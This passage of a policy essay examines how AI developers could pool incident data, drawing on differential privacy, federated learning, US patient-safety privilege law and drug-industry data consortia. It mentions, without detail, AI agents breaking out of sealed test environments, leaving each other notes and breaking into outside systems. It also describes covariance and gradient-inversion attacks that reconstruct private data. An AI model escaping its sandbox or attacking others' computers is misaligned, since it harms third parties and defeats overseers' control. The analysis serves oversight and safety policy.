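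Even with these loose settings, the noise affected the findings. It raised the average length of the first course of treatment from 180 to 190 days before the first wave and from 255 to 287 days after, and it lowered the *p*-value from 0.09 to 0.051, almost the usual threshold for significance. This happened partly because each hospital added its own noise before sending its results. If six developers did that at *ε* = 0.5, the standard deviation of the total noise would rise from 2.8 to 6.9, about half the true count. Ryffel and colleagues suggest that secure aggregation could help, because a network could then add the noise once, to the total.

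### Attacks on the summaries

An analyst who sends enough harmless-looking queries may be able to reconstruct the original records. Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, did this with version 6.2.0 of DataSHIELD, using a test dataset of synthetic patients. They uploaded columns of random numbers to a site and asked for the covariance between each column and the patients' body mass index. Covariance is a routine statistic that measures how two things vary together. Because the researchers knew the random numbers, each answer gave them one equation about the hidden values. With 250 equations for 250 patients, they recovered every patient's body mass index with an error of at most 0.000000000002.

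Each answer passed DataSHIELD's checks, since each summarized data from 250 people. Adding noise didn't stop the attack, because the researchers could repeat it and average the noise away. A privacy budget prevents this by limiting the number of queries.

DataSHIELD's default settings now block the upload function that Huth and colleagues used. A custodian still has to choose a stricter setting to block the functions known to help with subtraction attacks, in which an analyst compares two groups that differ by one person. Avraam and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can eliminate the risk of disclosure, only reduce it.

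Federated learning can also leak a site's data. An attacker who sees the update a site sent can guess the data behind it, calculate the update that guess would have produced, and adjust the guess until the two updates match. Researchers have recovered recognizable images this way, but often from simple models under artificial conditions.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues tested the attack on modern image models in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025). They assumed a coordinator that follows the rules but studies everything it receives, and concluded that reconstruction is improbable in realistic setups, even if an update comes from a single image. Most of them work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company, so the result suits their employer, but they built a stronger attack than earlier ones to make the test fair. They say their conclusion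 doesn't cover a coordinator that tampers with the model, or data other than images.

AI transcripts are mostly text, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that updates from language models may expose sensitive text. Even a few recovered words could give an attacker a password or the key part of a jailbreak, whereas a blurry fragment of an X-ray may be worthless.

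The uncertainty can end a project. In Sweden, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to the hospital. The privacy regulator concluded that an attacker might be able to extract patients' information from the shared model weights, and the providers didn't extend the pilot. According to Valadi and colleagues, Swedish regulators have since become more favorable to federated learning, as long as users assess the specific risks.

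### A trial with seven companies

Companies have already pooled data on security incidents in roughly this way. In 2020, researchers at MIT combined data on 50 incidents from seven companies averaging 50,000 employees (MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*). Their system, SCRAM, used multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that includes secure aggregation. Each company contributed encrypted data, then used its own key to help unlock only the final results.

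All seven companies said they had blocked unauthorized network ports, yet attacks through those ports caused many of the most expensive losses. Each company might have blamed its own case on bad luck, but the combined figures suggested that the companies were wrong about how well a basic defense was working. Several AI developers made a similar mistake about their sealed test environments.

The SCRAM researchers used an established list of nearly 200 security actions to classify what had gone wrong. AI developers don't have an equivalent list yet.

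SCRAM's results were less private than its inputs. In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Magrefty showed that the combined figures could reveal sensitive information about individual companies, and that existing privacy methods were inadequate for such small groups. Magrefty proposes alternatives, such as turning figures into yes-or-no questions and randomly changing some of the answers. These reduce the risk but make the results somewhat less accurate. A network of six AI developers would be even smaller than SCRAM's.

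### What a query can't find out

A federated query can count the incidents that developers have labeled "setup error", but someone has to read the transcripts to check whether the labels are right. Similarly, in the French cancer study, software could select patients by treatment and date, but doctors at each hospital had to decide by hand who met the other criteria.

Developers could send an AI model along with the query to read the transcripts at each company and return only counts. This would be faster and is probably worth trying for simple questions. But the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in described their AI readers as often unreliable, and a federated analyst, unlike those investigators, couldn't check the answers against the original text.

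Unforeseen failures are even harder to find this way. Before May 2026, probably no one would have thought to ask how many agents had left notes for each other in a package store. A broader query, such as one for unusual traffic between test environments, might have detected the activity, but someone inside OpenAI would still have had to interpret the number.

The method also relies on every member to count correctly. If D reported no break-outs instead of seven, the pooled rate would fall from 5.6 to 2.8 per million. Without masks, the other members might question D's zero, but secure aggregation hides it from them. *SAFELearning* (2021) describes the same weakness in federated learning, where a participant can submit false updates that are difficult to detect. D could also undercount by mistake. Anthropic's first search of its own tests missed an incident that it found only weeks later.

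The best remedy is probably for someone to check each figure before the developer masks it. METR's staff, who already work inside some of the companies, could reread a sample of the runs a developer recorded as clean. The developer could also give the coordinator a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, so that an auditor could later confirm that the developer had submitted the figure METR checked. D's lawyers might advise against both measures, because a written finding that D had missed seven break-outs would be useful evidence for anyone suing the company.

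## Incident reports protected from lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. A company that investigates its own mistake may therefore create evidence that can be used against it. Hospitals had this problem long before AI developers did. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, called for a national system in which hospitals could learn from each other's errors, and Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the Act, error reports that hospitals send to outside safety experts are privileged, which means they cannot be demanded or used as evidence in court.

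### How the 2005 Act works

The outside experts work for patient safety organizations, or PSOs. A PSO can be a company, a nonprofit or part of a hospital group, but health insurers can't run one. PSOs get no federal money for this work. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency that doesn't regulate hospitals, keeps the official list. To be listed, a PSO must make patient safety its main activity, employ qualified staff and have contracts with more than one health care provider.

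The privilege covers "patient safety work product", which the U.S. Code details in *§ 299b–22* and the definitions before it. A document qualifies if a hospital prepares it for a PSO and sends it there, or if it records analysis done within the hospital's "patient safety evaluation system", the process (in practice often a database) the hospital uses to collect and study material for the PSO. The PSO's own analysis also qualifies.

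With few exceptions, courts can't order a hospital to hand over work product, and plaintiffs can't use it as evidence. A separate confidentiality rule forbids anyone who holds work product from disclosing it except as permitted. Each knowing or reckless disclosure of identifiable material carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Employers can't punish staff for reporting in good faith.

Under the Act, a hospital can share work product through a permitted route without losing the protection. Attorney-client privilege, by contrast, usually ends when a company shows a document to outsiders, so a company that relies on its lawyers to keep an investigation secret can't easily share the lessons.

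The Act does not protect medical charts, bills or any other original record, and sending a copy to a PSO does not change that. In a criminal case, a judge who reads work product in private and finds evidence of a crime that prosecutors can't reasonably get elsewhere can release it.

### One medication error

Here is how an invented error would pass through the system:

1. A doctor prescribes hydroxyzine, which relieves itching. A nurse types "HYD" into the ward's drug cabinet, picks hydralazine from the list by mistake, and gives the patient a drug that lowers blood pressure. The patient faints but recovers in a few hours.
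2. The nurse records the wrong drug in the patient's chart, which the privilege does not cover.
3. If state law requires a report, the hospital fills in the state's form and keeps its copy outside the patient safety evaluation system. The privilege doesn't cover the form either.
4. The nurse files a fuller account inside the system. A team interviews staff and writes a root cause analysis, which traces an error back to the conditions that allowed it. The team finds that the cabinet lists drugs after only three letters, and that nurses had complained about this months earlier. Both documents are privileged.
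5. The hospital sends them to its PSO, which finds 11 similar mix-ups at other hospitals and advises all its members to make their cabinets require five letters.
6. If the PSO contributes to the national database, it converts the report to AHRQ's Common Formats, a standard set of forms and definitions, and sends it to the PSO Privacy Protection Center. A contractor there removes whatever could identify the patient, the staff or the hospital. AHRQ never sees the identifiable version.
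7. The report joins the Network of Patient Safety Databases as one more medication error. AHRQ publishes a figure only when enough reports lie behind it to keep them confidential, as AHRQ's *NPSD Data Reporting Tools* explains.

If the patient sues, the patient's lawyer can get the chart, the state's form and the cabinet's electronic log, and can question the nurses under oath, but can't get the analysis that mentions the earlier complaints. A nurse would have to acknowledge those complaints if asked, but the lawyer would have to think to ask.

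Step 6 took years to get working. The Privacy Protection Center could receive reports starting in 2012, but by 2017 it had released nothing to the national database, because removing identifying details also removed much of what made the data useful. AHRQ put the first results online in June 2019, 14 years after Congress passed the Act.

### Whether it made hospitals safer

The inspector general of the US health department surveyed a random sample of hospitals about PSOs in 2018 and got 474 replies. According to HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), 59% of general hospitals worked with a PSO. Of those, 97% found it valuable and 80% thought its feedback had helped prevent further errors. One hospital had tracked down a faulty medical device after a warning from its PSO. Because these hospitals had chosen to use a PSO, their opinions are better evidence of satisfaction than of safety.

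PSOs hold "safe tables", confidential meetings at which staff from different hospitals discuss what went wrong. These meetings involve little paperwork and are among the most popular help PSOs offer. One PSO said its membership had quadrupled since it started them, and that hospitals reluctant to submit reports would still talk. AI developers could hold similar meetings before they agree on a reporting format.

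The national database has done much worse. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that only three of the 44 PSOs working with hospitals sent it any data in 2022. The review counts 200,110 reports that year, while AHRQ's *NPSD Chartbooks* gives 59,565. Both numbers are small compared with the 500,000 reports a year that one PSO told the inspectors it collects. Press Ganey, a company that runs another PSO, analyzed 870,733 events for its 2026 report. The national database averaged about 309,000 reports a year over the ten years to 2025. Pennsylvania's state system received 326,672 in 2025, according to the Patient Safety Authority (2026), which runs it.

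A patient safety organization (PSO) has little reason to contribute, because it must pay to convert its reports and gets back mostly broad trends. The Common Formats also fit many events badly, and one PSO told the inspectors in 2018 that up to 80% of the events it received went under "other". Even a full database couldn't provide error rates, because, as AHRQ's *Data Submissions Dashboard* notes, contributors choose what to send.

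Some hospitals also don't believe the promise of confidentiality. They worry that the health department will pass their reports to the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, and that the agency could then penalize them. AHRQ can't see which hospital a report came from, but the fear has persisted.

Any national effect of PSOs on patients is hard to find. Inspectors found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008, when the first PSOs were opening, and 25% did in 2018. That comparison can't separate the effect of PSOs from other changes in those years. But hospitals' own surveillance missed 49% of the harm in 2018, so hospitals couldn't report those events to PSOs. Even among 48 detected cases with sufficient records, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm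 events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

The 2025 review concluded that the program's promise "remains unfulfilled" after 20 years. The review suggested trying federated analysis, among other things. AHRQ had carried out two of its four recommendations by March 2026, but the one on new technology was still open (HHS OIG).

### Records that the state also requires

Courts have spent more than a decade deciding whether the privilege applies when state law requires a hospital to report the same event. In 2014 the Kentucky Supreme Court held that reports created to comply with state law were not privileged. Two years later it took a broader view of the privilege in a case summarized in Horty Springer's *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016). If a hospital meets its state duties with separate documents, a court has no reason to examine its patient safety evaluation system.

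Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of medical errors. The state's supreme court ruled that a hospital can't withhold those records by choosing to put them in a federal reporting system (Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017)). The US Supreme Court declined to hear appeals in that case and the first Kentucky case. One PSO told inspectors that some Florida hospitals did not report patient safety information because they were unsure of the legal protections.

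The first federal appeals court to consider whether the Act protects files that a hospital also uses for other purposes sided with the hospital. Tara Loux, a surgeon dismissed after surgical errors, sued for discrimination and asked for files on colleagues who had made errors and kept their jobs. A lower court ordered the hospital to hand over the files because it had also used them for purposes other than reporting to a PSO. In *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit found no "sole purpose" test in the Act and told the lower court to reconsider. The hospital had kept its reports to the state in a different system, which helped its case.

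In December 2025, the Kentucky Supreme Court ruled on a request from a patient who fell during a hospital stay and wanted an 8-page incident report and a 40-page root cause analysis (Kentucky Supreme Court, 2025). The patient could have the incident report, which state rules required, but not the root cause analysis (Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports*). In practice, a careful hospital now keeps state-required reports and its own analyses in separate files.

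### England's national reporting system

England has collected far more reports without a comparable privilege. Its National Reporting and Learning System began in 2003. Staff filed reports in their hospital's own software, which sent them to the national system without names. Reporting was voluntary at first, but from 2010 hospitals had to report deaths and severe harm. In its later years the system received more than two million reports a year, several times as many as the US database, although England has about a sixth of the US population. NHS England replaced it with Learn from Patient Safety Events in 2024.

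National staff read the most serious reports and search the rest for patterns. In three years of reports, they found more than 200 about patients who needed oxygen but had been connected to an outlet for ordinary air. No single hospital would have seen many of these cases. The staff warned every hospital in 2016, but the problem continued, and a second alert in 2021 required physical changes, such as capping air outlets that a ward did not need.

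Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues analyzed 5.9 million of the reports in 2015. About 70% described events that harmed nobody, and fewer than 1% involved severe harm or death. How much a hospital reported had no clear relationship to its death rate, so the counts were not useful for ranking hospitals. Hospitals with more legal claims per bed reported less. That could mean that fear of lawsuits discourages reporting, or that hospitals with good reporting make fewer mistakes that lead to lawsuits.

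English hospitals may have less to fear from a report because a state-run scheme pays negligence claims against them. Since 2014 they have also had to tell patients about serious errors, so they would gain less by keeping a report secret. AI developers have no such scheme and, in most cases, no duty to tell the people their systems affect about serious errors.

England strongly protects a small number of investigations. Since October 2023 the law has generally barred the Health Services Safety Investigations Body from disclosing what witnesses tell it, unless the High Court orders otherwise. In 2025 the government accepted a recommendation to move this body into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals. Witnesses may be less candid if the organization holding their interviews can also penalize their employer.

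### NASA's reporting system for pilots

Aviation solved that problem by having an agency other than the regulator collect the reports. Pilots and other aviation workers report errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA cannot punish them, and it removes identities from the reports and returns the slip with the reporter's name. The FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within 10 days, but not for crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders, according to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the system as the gold standard for voluntary reporting, with more than two million reports since the mid-1970s. But when the railroad regulator set up a similar system,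 also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroads joined.

### What nine industries have in common

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability. Companies won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that fines them for those mistakes, and a body that promises never to punish anyone can't hold companies responsible. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two goals.

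In most of these industries, companies must report serious harm, usually to a regulator, while reporting near misses is voluntary. Wei and Heim report a broad consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. They cite one estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, so a system limited to serious harm would miss most of what could be learned. But mandatory reporting can also change behavior. In one study they cite, requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%.

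Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete more intensely over technical secrets, and they don't have the unions that help run some of the FAA's other programs. Developers could also become close enough to their regulator to influence it. Wei and Heim don't weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits. On lawsuits, they mainly advise governments to decide in advance whether a plaintiff can demand the reports.

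Who receives the reports would affect how much developers trust the system. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) supports a voluntary federal hub whose data the government could also use to write standards. Developers might hesitate to report candidly if the government could use their reports to draft rules against them. A body like NASA, with technical staff and no authority over AI companies, would probably receive better reports.

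### What the Act would protect at an AI developer

If Congress copied the 2005 Act for AI, it would cover roughly the following:

| Hospital record | AI equivalent | Privileged? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chart, drug cabinet log | Transcript, tool calls, network logs | No |
| Form required by the state | Report to California or the European Commission | No |
| Nurse's account written for the PSO | Engineer's account written for a safety organization | Yes |
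| Root cause analysis | Analysis of why the safeguards failed | Yes |
| PSO's comparison of similar errors | Comparison of similar failures at several developers | Yes |

The first row would disappoint developers, because transcripts are often what they most want to keep out of court. A plaintiff could still demand a transcript, because it is an original record that the developer makes anyway. What the company's staff later wrote about it for the safety organization would stay private.

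An AI law copied from the Act would still make it safer to share transcripts. Under the Act, a plaintiff can't force a PSO to hand over original records that are reasonably available elsewhere. If a consortium held transcripts from six developers, the same rule would make lawyers request them from each developer instead of getting them all from the consortium.

The privilege would also help with checking the figures in a federated query. If METR reread a developer's runs and found seven break-outs that the developer had missed, the privilege would cover METR's written finding, provided METR wrote it as part of the protected system, but it would not cover the seven transcripts.

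Developers can't protect incident reports from lawsuits by themselves. A data use agreement binds the companies that sign it, but a court can still order any of them to produce the reports. SAFE, the exchange proposed after the summer's break-ins, has this weakness.

### Arguments for and against a privilege

The argument for a privilege is that people write less when they expect their words to be used against them in court. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery. Among hospitals that joined a patient safety organization (PSO), 83% called the legal protections a very important reason for joining. Companies worried about lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would leave both other developers and plaintiffs with less information.

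However, a company could also use the privilege to hide information the public should have. Patient advocates told the inspectors that some hospitals may report events to a PSO just to keep the information from patients and families. The inspectors did not establish whether this happens. Wei and Heim give examples from other industries of manufacturers using confidential settlements and court orders to hide product defects from the public.

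The danger may be greater with AI. A patient who faints after taking the wrong drug usually knows that something happened and can ask for the chart, but the first two companies Anthropic contacted about its break-ins had noticed nothing. Leaving transcripts unprotected does not help victims who don't know the transcripts exist.

Suppose that in May 2026 someone at OpenAI had written an analysis warning that agents were leaving each other notes and might soon break out. Sharing it with other developers could have prompted them to check their own tests. But in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, the same analysis could have been the best evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger and carried on. A privilege would make sharing the analysis more likely and prevent its use as evidence in the lawsuit.

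The effect of the privilege depends largely on whether companies would write the analysis without it. If a company would write it anyway to fix its product, protecting it only takes evidence away from victims, but if the company's lawyers would have told staff not to write it, plaintiffs lose nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of their incidents without any legal protection, which suggests that companies will write some of these documents regardless. But both companies had already lost the chance to keep quiet, or might soon have lost it, and nobody outside knows what they left out. Near misses that would otherwise stay private are a better test, and companies have disclosed few of them.

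A narrow privilege with conditions seems better than either extreme. It could cover only analysis that a developer promptly shares with the other members. The developer would have to preserve the transcripts and notify anyone its AI systems had harmed or whose computers they had broken into. The protection could also lapse if the developer identified a serious problem and didn't act on it within a set time. That last condition would make lawyers nervous, and some reports would probably go unwritten. But without it, a company could ignore its own warnings and still keep them out of court.

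### Trying a safe harbor first

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors, a less drastic measure that removes a penalty but doesn't keep documents out of court as a privilege does. For example, a regulator might promise not to fine a developer over a near miss that it reports within 10 days. The report could still be evidence in a private lawsuit, so a safe harbor would encourage candor less than a privilege would, but it would take nothing away from victims.

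GovAI's proposed rules on preserving data would make this protection harder to abuse, and developers would also have to plan fixes that someone later checks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, goes further both in protecting developers and in placing demands on them. It proposes shielding them from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith.

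A first pilot could run for a year or two and cover only an agent's attempts to leave a sealed test environment. The assessors already working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could compare each company's reports with its logs. Two companies are too few to prove that a safe harbor works in general, but if the logs showed fifty attempts and the companies had reported three, lawmakers would know that waiving fines was not enough to get companies to report fully.

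## When the members are competitors: pooled data in the drug industry

Legal protection would remove one reason for AI developers to hide their failures, but the developers would still be competitors. Hospitals and insurers seldom compete over the records they pool for research. Drug companies do compete over what they know about molecules, yet groups of them have pooled some of that knowledge since 2010. They started with old animal studies and now also pool data from active research programs.

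### eTOX and the honest broker

Before giving a new drug to people, companies test it on animals to find out what harm it does. They never publish most of these studies, and many of the drugs never reach the market. The studies are a kind of failure data, since they record a product's faults before release.

In 2010, 13 drug companies began pooling such studies in a project called eTOX, funded jointly by the European Commission and the industry. They had to extract results from paper and PDF archives that even the owners sometimes found hard to search, according to *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*.

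The companies chose Lhasa Limited, a British charity with long experience of handling confidential data, as their honest broker. Lhasa hosted the combined database, and a mixture of contracts, physical security and software controlled who could see each study. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* describes three levels:

- **Public data**, which people outside the project could also use.
- **Non-confidential shared data**, which every participant could see but nobody outside could.
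- **Confidential shared data**, which only the owner and Lhasa could see. Researchers building a model had to sign a secrecy agreement with the owner first.

A company could contribute a study to the database without its rivals ever reading it. Researchers used the database to compare new drugs with similar ones that companies had already tested, and to train models that predict toxicity. The database held more than 4,000 company studies at an early count.

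eTOX pooled only summary results. In its successor, eTRANSAFE, companies went further and shared results for individual animals. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* puts the total at more than 10,000 studies. That is decent evidence that companies found the first project useful, though it doesn't show how many dangerous drugs they dropped sooner because of it.

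Researchers disagree about how much data competing drug companies can pool. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* argues that confidentiality and intellectual property make it infeasible for companies to merge their private datasets. eTOX suggests that they can, at least for old safety studies held by a charity. But eTOX contained only what companies chose to donate, and *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* notes that companies often refuse to share data even on compounds that failed.

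### TransCelerate: sharing without public money

Ten drug companies founded TransCelerate, a nonprofit, in 2012 to work on shared problems in drug development. A sister organization, BioCelerate, funded by its members, later took on toxicology data. BioCentury's *Transcending TransCelerate* reports that BioCelerate started cautiously, with six members when TransCelerate had 19, and a single project while the companies looked for other safe topics.

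Their platform, DataCelerate, opened in 2018. Members upload toxicology results with identifying details removed, the platform converts them to a common format, and other members can download them. Mike Graziano of Bristol-Myers Squibb, who led the project, said the companies took part so they could learn from each other and develop drugs more efficiently (Ross, 2018, *DataCelerate Harmonizes Data, Unifies Companies During Drug Development*). In 2019 the platform added data from the control groups of clinical trials. Patients in a control group don't take the new drug, so their results reveal little about it.

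TransCelerate's *How Shionogi and Bristol Myers Squibb Leverage Data Sharing* gives an example of how members benefit. Researchers at Shionogi, a Japanese drug company, wanted to understand damage to the adrenal glands, so they searched the database by drug class and found two relevant studies. However, this is TransCelerate's own success story. In 2021 TransCelerate said BioCelerate was working to increase the amount of data and the use of the platform, which suggests that neither had been high enough.

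### MELLODDY: learning from data nobody else can see

From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, tried to learn from each other's private research without revealing it. Their project, MELLODDY, also received European public funding. It dealt with assays, which are laboratory tests of what a molecule does, such as whether it blocks a certain protein. Companies use the results to train models that predict how an untested molecule will behave.

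*MELLODDY* (2022) reports that the combined data covered more than 2.6 billion results from over 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays. The companies used federated learning and divided the model into two parts. The first part turned a molecule's structure into a general description useful for many kinds of prediction. All ten companies trained this part together, with secure aggregation after every round, as *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* explains. The second part used that description to predict the results of one company's own assays, and it never left that company. The companies didn't have to reveal what their assays measured or agree on a common list of assays.

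Even the similarity between two companies' molecules was secret, because it could show that they were working on the same idea. This made testing difficult, because the model would look better than it was if one company's test molecules closely resembled another's training molecules. The usual safeguard is to compare all the molecules with each other, but *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* rules this out for secret data. Instead, each company had to sort its own molecules by the same rule, so that similar ones ended up in the same group at every company.

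Each company then compared the joint model with one it had trained alone. All ten saw slight improvements. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a gain of 4% for predicting whether a molecule is active and 2% for predicting how active it is. These percentages are shares of the remaining distance to a perfect score, so a model that had scored 0.70 out of 1 on the first task would rise to about 0.712. The models also became more widely useful, as a measure of how often they could make a confident prediction rose by a median of 12%.

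The gains were markedly larger for pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and removes a drug) and for standard panels of safety tests. One explanation is that companies run much the same tests on very different molecules. A former leader of AstraZeneca's work on MELLODDY argues in Apheris' *Where ADMET models break and why federation is the right fix* that how well the members' data complement each other matters more than how much data there is. Apheris sells federated learning software, but the project's own results support this view, since adding more data helped less and less. *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development* reports that companies that contributed a lot of data still benefited. This matters for AI because the largest developers might otherwise expect to give more than they get.

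Getting ten companies to agree was slow. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by someone who joined the earliest discussions, describes the start of the project as painful.

### Protein structures from active research

The newest project produced a much bigger improvement. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and AI models can predict the shape the two form together. But only about 10,600 of the more than 240,000 structures in the main public archive include a drug. Drug companies hold many more privately.

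In March 2025, Apheris' *AlQuraishi lab's OpenFold3 to Be Fine-Tuned with Pharma Industry Data* (2025) announced that AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson would use federated learning to improve OpenFold3, an open model from Columbia University. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October. The five companies trained it on 20,167 private structures, about tripling the relevant data, and tested it on another 1,056 that they had held back:

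| Model | Accurate where drug and protein meet | Drug placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the project | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2, the best public model tested | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| OpenFold3 after the project | 52.1% | 46.8% |

On MELLODDY's scale, this gain is about a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. The comparison favors the newer project, though, because MELLODDY started from a model already trained on one company's private data, whereas the original OpenFold3 had been trained on none. Still, the joint model also beat every model that a company had trained on its own structures alone.

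The researchers also trained a control model on only the latest public structures, and it did clearly worse, according to 网易's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026). They attacked the finished model to try to extract its training data and found no usable leak. Nobody has yet tested the finished model on public benchmarks or against the newest models, so its lead may be smaller than it appears in the table.

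Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* emphasizes that the work took less than ten weeks, but that counts only from the first joint training run. About 18 months passed between the announcement in March 2025 and the results in September 2026. Each company's security staff had to approve the software, and all five companies had to convert their files to one format, which was reportedly the hardest part. Every round of training also had to wait for the slowest member.

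The companies evidently found it worthwhile. Three of them, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, have joined AstraZeneca in a second project, which aims to predict how tightly molecules attach to proteins.

### Which conditions AI developers could meet

The four projects had less in common than one might expect:

| | eTOX | DataCelerate | MELLODDY | OpenFold3 project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
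| Data | Old animal studies | Animal studies and control groups | Assay results | Structures from active research |
| Could rivals read it? | Some of it | Yes | No | No |
| Public money? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Who ran it? | A charity | The members' nonprofit | Members and technical partners, with divided control | A software company |

**Public money** was optional, and large AI developers don't need it, but it may still affect who benefits. The OpenFold3 companies own the improved model, and in 2025 they had no plans to offer it to anyone else, according to Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*. A government that helped pay for an AI consortium could ask it to share its lessons with smaller developers and the public.

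A neutral operator would be harder to find in AI. MELLODDY and the OpenFold3 project both ran on Amazon's cloud, which was acceptable because Amazon wasn't one of the competing drug companies. But three of the biggest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI. A consortium would have to use a smaller provider, buy its own machines, or persuade the other members that a rival hosting their data couldn't see it.

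METR is the obvious candidate for honest broker, but it also publishes judgments about the companies it works inside. Lhasa's job was to look after the drug companies' data, so a company could give it an embarrassing study without worrying that Lhasa would publish criticism of it. Dividing the work would probably be better. METR could check that each developer's records were complete, while a separate charity stored them and applied something like eTOX's three levels. The charity would need excellent security, since one break-in could expose every member's failures.

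How closely data relates to current products seems to matter mainly when rivals can read it. Drug companies let each other see old animal studies and control groups, but for chemical structures from active research they used federated learning, which doesn't require sharing the raw data. AI developers' most useful records concern models that are on sale or about to be. Developers could wait until they retire a model to share its transcripts. Some of the lessons would still apply, because newer models can repeat an older model's failures, as they did in Anthropic's simulation.

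But a transcript that arrives a year late is no use as a warning. Developers would need to send a short warning immediately, with enough detail for others to check their own systems, and put the full record in the archive later. Drug companies rarely face this problem, because a rival's toxicity result is still useful after several years.

A consortium can more easily offer members **something in return**. In the OpenFold3 project, only participating companies receive the resulting model. Similarly, Eli Lilly lets smaller companies use some of its AI models if they let Lilly train the models on their data, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. An AI consortium could share its transcripts only with developers that contribute their own. It shouldn't restrict urgent warnings that way, because if a developer misses one, the harm will fall on the people its agents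 attack.

**A gain that each member can measure** may be the most important condition, and whether developers would see one depends on what they pool. MELLODDY's method would suit a jailbreak detector. Developers could jointly train the part that recognizes suspicious patterns, while each kept a separate part that decides what breaks its own rules. They wouldn't have to agree on what counts as a jailbreak, and each could compare the joint detector with its own. The gain might be small, though. If joint training reduced missed attacks by 4%, matching the improvement in MELLODDY's models, a detector that catches 90% of attacks would catch 90.4%.

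When incidents are rare, a developer would struggle to tell from its incident counts whether sharing data had reduced them. Suppose its agents break into an outside system in 1 of every 23,500 test runs, as Anthropic's did, and shared data halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the developer would need more than a million runs before joining and as many after, even if every run were independent. It would probably replace the model before completing that many runs.

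Turning each shared incident into a test would be quicker. If one developer reports that its agents left each other notes in a package store, the others can build a similar store in a sealed environment and see what their own agents do. Each would know within days or weeks whether it had the same problem, and the consortium could count how often a shared incident had revealed a problem at another developer.

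## What incident data would give away

To recreate another developer's incident as a test, engineers need detailed information about how it happened, and the developer may have wanted to keep any of those details private. Health data rules mostly guard against one danger, that someone will recognize a patient. In an AI consortium, a record might reveal which company it came from, contain trade secrets, help criminals, or give other members material for their own products.

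Security specialists want more sharing anyway. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among priorities for AI security. They ranked it sixth for cost-effectiveness, which seems fair given how much work it takes to share these records safely.

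### Telling six companies apart

Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates. Picking out one person from the 58 million in OpenSAFELY takes about 26 answers, because 2^26 is about 67 million. For one of six AI developers, three are enough.

A single fact can sometimes identify the company in a report with no names in it. If such a report described about 1,200 agents sharing an improvised message board during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, anyone who followed the news that summer would know the company was OpenAI. The name of a test, an unusual tool or the date of an outage could also identify a company.

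Even without such facts, a model's writing style can identify it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the same prompts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, then trained a classifier to guess which model had written each one. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The models date from 2024, but newer models probably have recognizable styles too.

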